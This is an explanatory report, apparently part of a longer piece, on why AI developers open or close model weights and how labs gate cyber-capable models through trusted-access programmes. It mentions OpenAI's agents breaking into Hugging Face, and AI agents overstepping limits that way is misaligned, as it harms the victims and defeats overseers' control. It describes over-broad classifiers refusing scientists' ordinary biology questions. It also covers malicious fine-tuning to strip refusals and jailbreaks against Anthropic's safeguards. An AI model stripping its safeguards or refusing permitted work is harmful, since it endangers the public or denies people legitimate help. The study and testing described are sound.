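### Fully open models

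A few developers publish nearly everything. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released its first OLMo language model in February 2024 with the weights, the training code, the training text and hundreds of copies of the model saved during training. In 2025 it added a tool that searches the training text for passages matching the model's output, so users can look for documents that might explain why an OLMo model often uses a word such as "delve". Researchers can also continue training from one of the saved copies on different data and see how the model changes.

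Ai2 faces the same problems that keep other developers quiet. Much of its training text comes from the web, and the people who wrote it still own the copyright. EleutherAI was just as open about the Pile, and in 2023 a Danish group representing publishers and other rights holders got Books3, part of the Pile, taken offline. Ai2's openness also makes it an easy target for a lawsuit, though it has less money than Anthropic to attract one.

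In August 2026, soon after the open letter on open weights, James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI argued in *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* that the letter's signatories were asking for too little. He calls a model with public weights and secret data "open distribution". People can run it but cannot study how its data shaped its cultural assumptions or check how fairly it represents different groups. He also points out that the main designs behind today's models came from published research that other labs could test and improve.

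Landay wants developers to reach the top class of the Model Openness Framework, but where they can't release the data, Stanford HAI would accept a thorough account of it that outsiders can audit. This is close to the Open Source Initiative's position. It would address the privacy objection but not the commercial one, so Landay looks to universities, which can work on longer timelines and don't need to sell a product.

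Apertus supports Landay's case, since two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built it and published its data and methods. The largest version released in 2025 had 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Researchers can study many questions about data with a small open model, but Landay also wants them to test new designs at the scale where new behaviour appears. Universities would need far more computing power for that, and most of it belongs to the companies he criticises for secrecy.

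## Why did Meta close its best models while OpenAI released open ones?

Universities that want to study a model near the frontier usually have to wait for a company to publish one. In the United States in 2024, the obvious company was Meta, because OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2. By the autumn of 2026, Meta had closed its best models and OpenAI had released open ones, so the two had nearly the same policy of keeping their best models closed and publishing weaker ones.

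| Date | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Releases Llama 3.1; Zuckerberg argues for open source | — |
| January 2025 | — | Altman says it has been "on the wrong side of history" |
| March 2025 | — | Altman announces an open-weight model |
| June and July 2025 | Zuckerberg promises care over what Meta opens | Altman delays the model twice |
| August 2025 | — | Releases gpt-oss, then the closed GPT-5 |
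| April 2026 | Launches Muse Spark as a closed model | — |
| July 2026 | Signs the open letter; Zuckerberg publishes his op-ed | Warns about open models, then signs the open letter |
| August 2026 | Releases the weights of the small Muse Glimmer | — |
| October 2026 | Launches the closed Muse Wonder; releases Muse Spark Open | — |

### Zuckerberg's case in 2024

Zuckerberg published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. His case was partly commercial. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give a model away and keep its main income, while a company that sells access could not. He also disliked the rules that Apple imposes on Meta's phone apps and did not want a rival to have similar control over Meta's AI. Outside developers who adopted Llama would build tools for it and find cheaper ways to run it, and Meta could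 use their work. He also argued, as Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* notes, that competition was so strong that publishing any one model gave away little advantage.

He also thought open models would be safer, because governments and large companies have more computing power than criminals and could keep small groups in check as long as everyone had models of a similar generation. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, objected in Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power.

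Zuckerberg never promised to make every model open. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would withhold a model if its abilities changed so much that releasing it openly seemed irresponsible.

### DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss

DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025, under a licence that allowed commercial use. It also sold hosted access for $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

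On 31 January a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the company would consider publishing weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that some colleagues disagreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's top priority. Two months later he announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model.

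He then delayed it twice. In June he moved the release to later in the summer because, he said, the researchers had done something unexpected and impressive. On 11 July he postponed it indefinitely to run more safety tests, giving the usual argument for caution that OpenAI could not take the weights back. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a much larger open-weight model, on the same day, so OpenAI may also have wanted time to improve its own. Still, OpenAI did the safety work and published it.

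OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Their Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use, including commercial use. The larger model could run on a single data-centre chip, and in OpenAI's tests it reasoned about as well as o4-mini, a small model the company was then selling. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, a closed model, and replaced o4-mini with it in ChatGPT.

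R1 was more awkward for Meta. DeepSeek had beaten Llama among open models and had used R1's answers to train two smaller models built on Llama. Zuckerberg had invited this kind of reuse, but a competitor was now getting the attention. CNBC reported in December 2025 that this had irritated some people at Meta.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

Developers normally test a model as they plan to ship it, with its refusals in place. That is a poor test of an open-weight model, because an attacker can remove the refusals and train the model further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to do what a capable attacker would do, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

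They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests, and then to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and plenty of computing power.

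The altered model scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, in both areas. OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of "High", the level in its safety rules at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. They concluded that gpt-oss might raise the biological abilities available to the public, but only slightly. OpenAI said the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

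The study is much better evidence than a test of the unaltered model would have been, but it measured only what OpenAI's staff could get out of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. Other people can keep trying with better methods and tools for as long as copies exist. A score on a biology test, high or low, also does not show how much the model would help someone do the laboratory work.

The comparisons have weaknesses as well. People could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, which monitored them, so a slightly weaker model could still be riskier once anyone could run it unmonitored. Comparing a model with what is already public is a reasonable way to measure marginal risk, the harm that a release adds, but it can miss how small additions add up, as OpenAI's comparisons between GPT-2 releases could. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the test and made the decision. Outside experts reviewed the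 method, and OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and rejected others.

### From Llama to Muse

Meta's own reversal began with Llama 4, a disappointing model it released in April 2025. Developers complained that the version Meta had entered in a popular ranking was not the version it had published. Meta never released the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth. The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) recounts that Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang in June, after Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Wang's company, Scale AI.

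On 30 July 2025, while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns. He said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). A Meta spokesperson said the company's position was unchanged and it expected to train both open and closed models.

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 with closed weights. Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). None had appeared by 28 July, when the Wall Street Journal published his op-ed, *The AI Future Is for Everyone*.

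In the op-ed, Zuckerberg asked whether superintelligence would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or available to everyone. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) also reports that he thought broad access would help with cybersecurity, as it had with open-source software, but that he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment for biological threats. His position on biological risk is closer to Amodei's than the rest of the op-ed suggests.

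Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* called the op-ed an illustration of "how cheap advocacy and good intentions can be", and said the Muse Spark models were unlikely to become open soon. Less than two weeks later, on 10 August, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. It also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model only five days before (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*).

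Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with Glimmer. He told Axios that centralization worried him more than any specific risk others were discussing (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). In remarks carried by the radio station WDEZ, he also argued that American labs face more restrictions on training data than foreign labs do, and that the government should reduce them. Authors suing over their books would say some of those restrictions protect their rights.

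Meta had promised Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks" and released it a little over nine weeks later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced it under a new name on 15 October, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirmed that it was version 1.2. It has 816 billion weights and can run on two powerful Apple desktop computers. Meta had given it extra safety training and said that it met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. Meta was to publish a full evaluation report later, whereas OpenAI had published its worst-case study along with the weights of its own release.

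When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it already had better models, which it kept closed. It had launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September and would not say whether it would open that model, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Three days before Muse Spark Open, it launched the stronger Muse Wonder. Wang said that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

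Zuckerberg could reply that his op-ed was about access, and that Meta plans to offer everyone free or affordable use of its models. Meta can do that with a closed model, but this does not address his worry about one organisation having too much control, because Meta can change or withdraw Muse Wonder whenever it likes.

### Criticism and Musk's lawsuit

If criticism led OpenAI to publish weights, it took years. People had been calling the company "ClosedAI" since 2020, but Altman didn't change his public position until 11 days after R1 came out.

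Musk made the most formal complaint when he sued OpenAI and Altman in February 2024. He claimed that the founders had agreed to run OpenAI as a non-profit and make its technology open unless safety weighed against it. He argued that GPT-4 was in practice Microsoft's secret property, and asked the court to order OpenAI to open its research and technology to the public again. OpenAI's founding papers mentioned open-sourcing technology, but only "when applicable".

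OpenAI answered by publishing old emails. In one from January 2016, Sutskever told Musk and others that the company should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". The exchange badly weakens the claim that Musk had been promised open models no matter what. It also shows that Sutskever planned to close the research years before OpenAI had a product to protect, though he wrote in the same email that openness was useful for recruiting.

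Musk dropped this case in June 2024 and filed another in federal court that August. By the time it went to trial in spring 2026, the main dispute was OpenAI's conversion from a charity into a business. In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not settle what OpenAI had promised about openness, and no court ordered it to publish a model.

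Criticism explains Meta's return to open weights slightly better, because the accusation of hypocrisy came just before Glimmer. But Zuckerberg had promised open models in April, and nobody can distil, test and package a model in two weeks. The criticism may have affected when Meta announced its plans for Muse Spark 1.2.

### Selling models and giving them away

Meta's 2024 argument for releasing weights depended on its not selling access to models. By July 2026 it was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, so publishing those weights would have created competitors for its own service. The licence for Muse Spark Open fits this explanation. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to use the model in products. This limit affects thousands of ordinary companies, whereas Llama 2's affected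 only a handful of giant ones. It helps Meta collect a share from businesses that resell the model, but does nothing to prevent misuse.

Fast Company Middle East argues that investors in closed labs will not get the returns they want if the product is free. This is a persuasive reason for OpenAI to keep its best models closed, but it hardly applies to gpt-oss, since few customers would choose it over GPT-5 for difficult work. The argument is less persuasive for Meta, which earns money from advertising, though its shareholders also want a return on the investment.

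Companies can also gain by lowering the price of whatever people use alongside their own product, as cheaper petrol helps to sell cars. The programmer Joel Spolsky described this strategy in 2002. Meta sells advertising in apps that AI could make more attractive, so it benefits if its rivals cannot charge much for AI. In July 2026 Zuckerberg called other labs' pricing "very extreme", and *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that advertising revenue lets Meta undercut them.

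But Meta was undercutting its rivals with a closed model. Wanting to lower rivals' prices is therefore a reason to sell at low prices, but not necessarily to publish weights. Publishing weights does put more pressure on prices, because other hosts can compete to offer the model and Meta cannot raise the price later. It also puts Meta's models on machines the company does not control, which Patience considers the main purpose of the August releases. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, suggests more simply that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that open weights gave it a way to stand out.

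European law may be another incentive. Kitson notes that the AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. Glimmer might benefit because its licence is permissive, but the restrictions in Muse Spark Open's licence probably disqualify it.

### Chinese competition

The release of DeepSeek's R1 best explains why OpenAI changed its position. The timing fits, and when OpenAI released gpt-oss, Altman said he wanted the world to build on open AI made in the United States. Zuckerberg made almost the same argument in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3.

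Chinese companies had their own commercial reasons to release open models. Shao and Graylin (2026), in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, argue that American chip controls left them short of computing power, so they published weights and let foreign cloud companies run the models for customers. This pushed prices down sharply. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%, but DeepSeek's V4 Flash still cost 60% less per task and scored almost as well.

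Yet Chinese competition cannot fully explain these choices, because it was just as strong when Meta closed Muse Spark. Competition seems to push a company to publish something, but the company still decides which model it can give away without losing too much.

It also pushed OpenAI in two directions. In July 2026, days before it signed the open letter, OpenAI was warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Its spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework for testing models and managing their risks, Axios reported. The warnings and the letter are barely compatible, and only because OpenAI had not explained how its framework would treat open models. OpenAI has good reason to leave that vague, since it sells closed models and publishes small open ones.

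Other American developers have also released or announced open models. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released an open-weight model called Inkling in 2026, and the startup Reflection announced Beam in October. Lambert judged Muse Spark Open the best American open model by some distance at that point, though still behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had come out in July and August. By December, Amazon's Ergo was the best American open model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Ergo was about six months behind the best public closed models, while the best Chinese open model was three months behind. Amazon rents out computers and Thinking Machines sells a service for fine-tuning open models, so both can earn money when customers adopt a model that is free to download.

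### Safety, and how to tell

Safety clearly affected how OpenAI released gpt-oss. The company delayed the model, tested attacks on it and published the results. It is harder to tell whether safety concerns determine which models stay closed, because a lab's newest model is usually both its most dangerous and its most valuable. Holding a model back for a few months before publishing it, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2, would make sense for safety or commercial reasons.

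After extra training, Meta judged Muse Spark 1.2 safe enough to open in October. The original Muse Spark from April was an earlier model in the same line, so it would probably have passed too, which makes danger a poor explanation for keeping it closed. Meta could answer that it had not yet done the extra training, or that opening the model in April would have added more risk because people could not yet download Kimi K3. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell whether the April model was safe enough to open.

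A better test would be a valuable but fairly harmless model, such as one that is excellent at making advertisements but useless at biology or hacking. If Meta kept it closed, that would suggest the motive was money. The opposite test would be an old model that no longer earned anything but could still help someone make a weapon. If a lab refused to publish it, that would show that safety matters to the lab. To test the effect of Chinese competition, one could see whether American companies keep publishing weights if Moonshot and DeepSeek stop. If a company made a release it had not already planned, when no competitor had just acted, that would be evidence that criticism had influenced it.

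Internal documents would be better still, as Sutskever's email shows. One possible source is the review by Meta's independent directors, who are to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether each release meets them. If Meta published those criteria and the directors' findings on Muse Wonder, outsiders could check whether the model had failed a safety test or Meta simply preferred to sell it.

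## Who should get the most capable models?

Outsiders cannot tell whether Muse Wonder is closed for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic explained its decision more fully in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from almost everyone because the model was so good at breaking into computers. It gave about 50 organisations hosted access so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

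Trusted access gives both camps something, because defenders can use the model while the developer can still watch them and cut them off. But so far, the labs have mostly decided for themselves who counts as a defender.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its scheme Project Glasswing. In its launch statement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It expected others to have such models before long, including people who would not use them safely. Anyone who finds a flaw can fix it or use it to break in, so Anthropic wanted the owners of important software to search first. It said it would need better safeguards before it could offer a model this strong to the public.

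It described three of the flaws, all of which the software's maintainers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

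The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and many supplied software to other organisations. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report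 that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

### More flaws than people could fix

Anthropic reported in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

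Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 (91%) were real but that only 1,094 were high or critical, so the model had overrated almost a third of the real flaws.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

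In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, pointed out that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. By convention, maintainers get 90 days to fix a flaw, and in May many still had weeks left. For many of the flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, so that others can later check that its account hasn't changed. But outsiders still had to trust Anthropic's totals.

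Schneier may be partly right about finding flaws. Anthropic itself wrote that many public models could find large numbers of them, though not the most sophisticated ones. Mythos Preview differed more clearly from other models in exploiting flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. This ability is a stronger reason to restrict the model than its skill at finding flaws, because a defender can often repair a flaw without a working attack.

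The shortage of people to make repairs also limits how much wider access would help. CyberScoop cited a joint report in which three security organisations warned that companies were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers using AI to move faster than defenders could patch. Companies with their own engineers did better. Customers of Claude Security, which ran on one of Anthropic's public models, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed this largely to businesses repairing their own code, which they can do without waiting for a volunteer.

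### One model under two names

On 9 June, Anthropic began selling a model of this strength to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could pay to use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners.

Separate AI systems called classifiers check what people ask Fable. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, an older and weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 in June) answers instead. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever this happened, but Fable also had hidden limits on AI research.

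If a programmer asks Fable 5 to reorganise a large program, Fable does the work itself. If a security tester asks it for code that exploits a flaw, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which has its own safeguards and may refuse. A tester at a Glasswing partner can make the same request to Mythos 5 and get the stronger model's help, but her access lifts only the cybersecurity safeguards, not the biology ones. Anthropic planned to lift only the biology safeguards for approved biologists.

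Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to the weaker model. That figure is an average across all users, but a security tester or a biologist might trigger the classifiers every day.

Anthropic narrowed the restrictions in September. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable 5.1 could now look for flaws, but requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) still went to an Opus model. The current versions, released on 9 November, keep the same division, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

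### Applying for Mythos

Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners itself. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for Mythos through the three tiers of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which also relaxes the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. These were the terms in early December:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
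| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

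An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid account and government photo identification, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must give their registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. For Red Team Access they also need background checks on staff and evidence of their work. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can supply a recent report or client reference.

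For the highest tier, Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and that the tier below does not allow the work they need to do. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify an applicant. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system to make it unavailable) or mass destruction of data.

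### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI had a similar arrangement before Anthropic launched Fable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI was vetting security researchers and organisations for access to a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, which they could use to hunt for flaws, study malware and work out how an attack had happened. As with Fable and Mythos, the public and vetted users got the same model with different safeguards.

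Google began with a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and repairs flaws. In July it limited the model to governments and trusted partners, according to Paganini (2026), in *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI, a Specialized AI Model*. On 2 September Google's vice president for security, Four Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, announced a standing scheme called the Fairwind Program. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes it as a head start for defenders such as governments, hospitals and telephone companies.

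When Google introduced its strongest model yet, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October, only selected cyber defenders could use it. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google planned to extend access to more Fairwind partners, then use their feedback to improve the safeguards before a wider release. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, described the conditions for joining Fairwind, which had more than 650 partners. Applicants undergo a background check. Partners may give access only to their own security, incident-response or testing teams, must log how those teams use the model, and may not pass access on.

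The restricted period lasted 13 days. On 10 November Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that the model was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers needed a subscription, which started at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

Google mainly used trusted access to decide who got Carbon first, while Anthropic, eight months after starting Glasswing, still requires users to apply for Mythos. The thirteen-day head start Google gave its partners was short. Anthropic had found that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, so a defender who discovered one on Carbon's first day might still have been fixing it when the public got the model. Google can answer that the public version has safeguards and that its partners already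 had other tools. Its case for such a quick release therefore depends heavily on those safeguards.

### Who chooses the defenders?

Axios objected that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. It reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Some of the first partners, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access could give them an advantage over competitors. In June, Axios described this as a possibility to watch for and had no evidence yet that excluded companies had fallen behind.

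Anthropic chose Glasswing partners whose software many other people depend on. This is a good reason to start with Apple or the Linux Foundation, because repairing their software protects far more people than repairing a small company's website. It is a weaker reason to choose one security company over a similar competitor. Glasswing was also very small compared with the need. It had about 200 members in June, when Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

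Anthropic has since made access easier for small defenders. Individuals can now apply for Defense Access, and in August the company announced a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). But the first partners keep an advantage, because Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier, while newcomers must show why they need it.

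Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw an organisation's access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic still decides. In its April announcement, the company suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body would resemble the neutral board that Stanford researchers proposed after GPT-2, and it would address complaints about favouritism better than more detailed entry rules written by Anthropic.

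Involving the US government puts some check on the company but disadvantages defenders in other countries. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and said it was working with the government to include more partners in the US and abroad. A hospital in another country may depend on the same software as an American one but have to wait longer for the model.

### Caution or a shortage of chips?

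Another suspicion, and a reasonable one, is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer Mythos Preview widely and presented the shortage as caution. Once partners had used their free credits, Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than twice the price of Fable 5. Anthropic planned to include even Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge subscribers extra for it until there was enough capacity.

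A shortage of computing power does not explain why Anthropic separated Fable from Mythos. They were the same model at the same price, and probably cost about the same to serve, yet Anthropic still vetted people for Mythos. If it had only wanted to ration computing power, it could have charged more or kept a waiting list. In the two months before Fable, the public could not use a model this strong at all, and caution, scarcity or both could plausibly explain that.

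Axios also pointed to a commercial motive. Selective access lets a lab earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from most people. This makes the arrangement easier for a company to accept than withholding the model completely, though it does not show that the danger is invented.

### Biologists and the weaker model

Scientists complained that their ordinary work was being sent to a weaker model. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In the launch announcement, it also advertised that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for its own protein experts. Drug designers outside Anthropic generally could not use that ability.

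Anthropic defended the broad restriction with an example. It tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapy. Although Anthropic had not trained them for the task, its strongest models did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A classifier cannot reliably distinguish a gene therapy researcher from a bioterrorist from the question alone.

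That is a good reason to be careful with research questions about viruses, but not to interrupt a student asking about basic cell biology. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards were too broad. By September, its biology classifiers fired 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions than they had at launch.

Professional researchers had to wait longer. In August Anthropic said that biologists and chemists would still be limited to its Opus models, even as it offered scientists more free use of its services. It had begun admitting people to a separate programme for the life sciences, developed with the US government, and by November organisations in biomedical research could apply for Mythos. Vetting suits this problem better than a classifier, because whether a request is legitimate or dangerous often depends on who is making it. But vetting favours people at established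 institutions, as Meta's checks on applicants for OPT-175B did.

### Did Anthropic release Fable too early?

People worried about misuse can make the opposite complaint, that Fable should have stayed private longer. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not built the strong safeguards a public release would need and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 and called the model's safeguards "robust enough".

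Anthropic said it had been improving its safeguards for months. It may also have lowered its standard for precision, which would make its two statements easier to reconcile. In the first, it wanted safeguards that could stop dangerous requests without blocking too many harmless ones. Fable's classifiers were deliberately broad, and Anthropic admitted it had accepted this to release the model sooner. That choice partly explains both the early release and why biologists were blocked.

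The evidence about the safeguards' strength was mixed. Anthropic invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method for using a model as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test before launch. A narrower jailbreak then prompted the US export order that took both models offline on 12 June, three days after their release. Anthropic restored them on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

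A safeguard that blocks 99% of attacks is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic aims to make such attempts slow and expensive enough that it can notice them and close the account. It therefore introduced a rule to keep business customers' Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, although it later let some of them opt out. This protection depends on customers using the models through a hosted service rather than running their own copies.

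Keeping Fable private for longer would also have left most defenders with weaker tools, and they might not have had long to prepare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. The June jailbreak suggests that Anthropic should have tested Fable for longer, but it is weaker evidence that the company should have kept the model private until its competitors caught up.

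### The break-in at Hugging Face

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's responders had to use the open-weight GLM-5.2 because hosted models would not help them. Responders investigating an intrusion have to give a model the intruder's commands and code, which can look much like a request for help with an attack.

Supporters of open weights can cite this incident because the closed models' safeguards hindered the victim as it tried to limit the damage from a closed lab's agents. People who favour restrictions can cite it too, since the intrusion shows what advanced models can do when control fails. They can also point out that GLM-5.2 is equally available to attackers.

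Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, even though its business depends on people sharing open models. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, so Hugging Face's responders should get fewer refusals next time.

That solved the problem for Hugging Face, but only after the attack. Anthropic's Defense Access tier now covers this kind of work. Although its two-day target is quick for a security check, that is a long wait for a company with an intruder in its network, so defenders need approval before an attack. Large companies with security teams will probably arrange this, while a small hospital may not know that the programme exists. Anthropic warns that even approved users may have some requests refused.

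An open-weight model is a useful backup in that situation because nobody has to approve the user, though the hospital would need someone who had tested the model in advance. The hospital could now choose the newer GLM-5.3, which is also available to the intruder.

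## What do governments demand?

A government can cut off access to a model even for a hospital that Anthropic has approved. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for everyone. The same administration had encouraged developers to publish their models' weights a year earlier, and it defended open weights again six weeks after the order.

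| Date | What the US government did | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Advised monitoring open weights without restricting them | Wider |
| January 2025 | Put the strongest closed models' weights under export control, but exempted published weights | Narrower for closed models |
| July 2025 | Encouraged open models in the AI Action Plan | Wider |
| 2 June 2026 | Set up a voluntary review of new models | Little immediate change |
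| 12 June 2026 | Barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Narrower |
| 25 June 2026 | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, a request that became public that day | Narrower |
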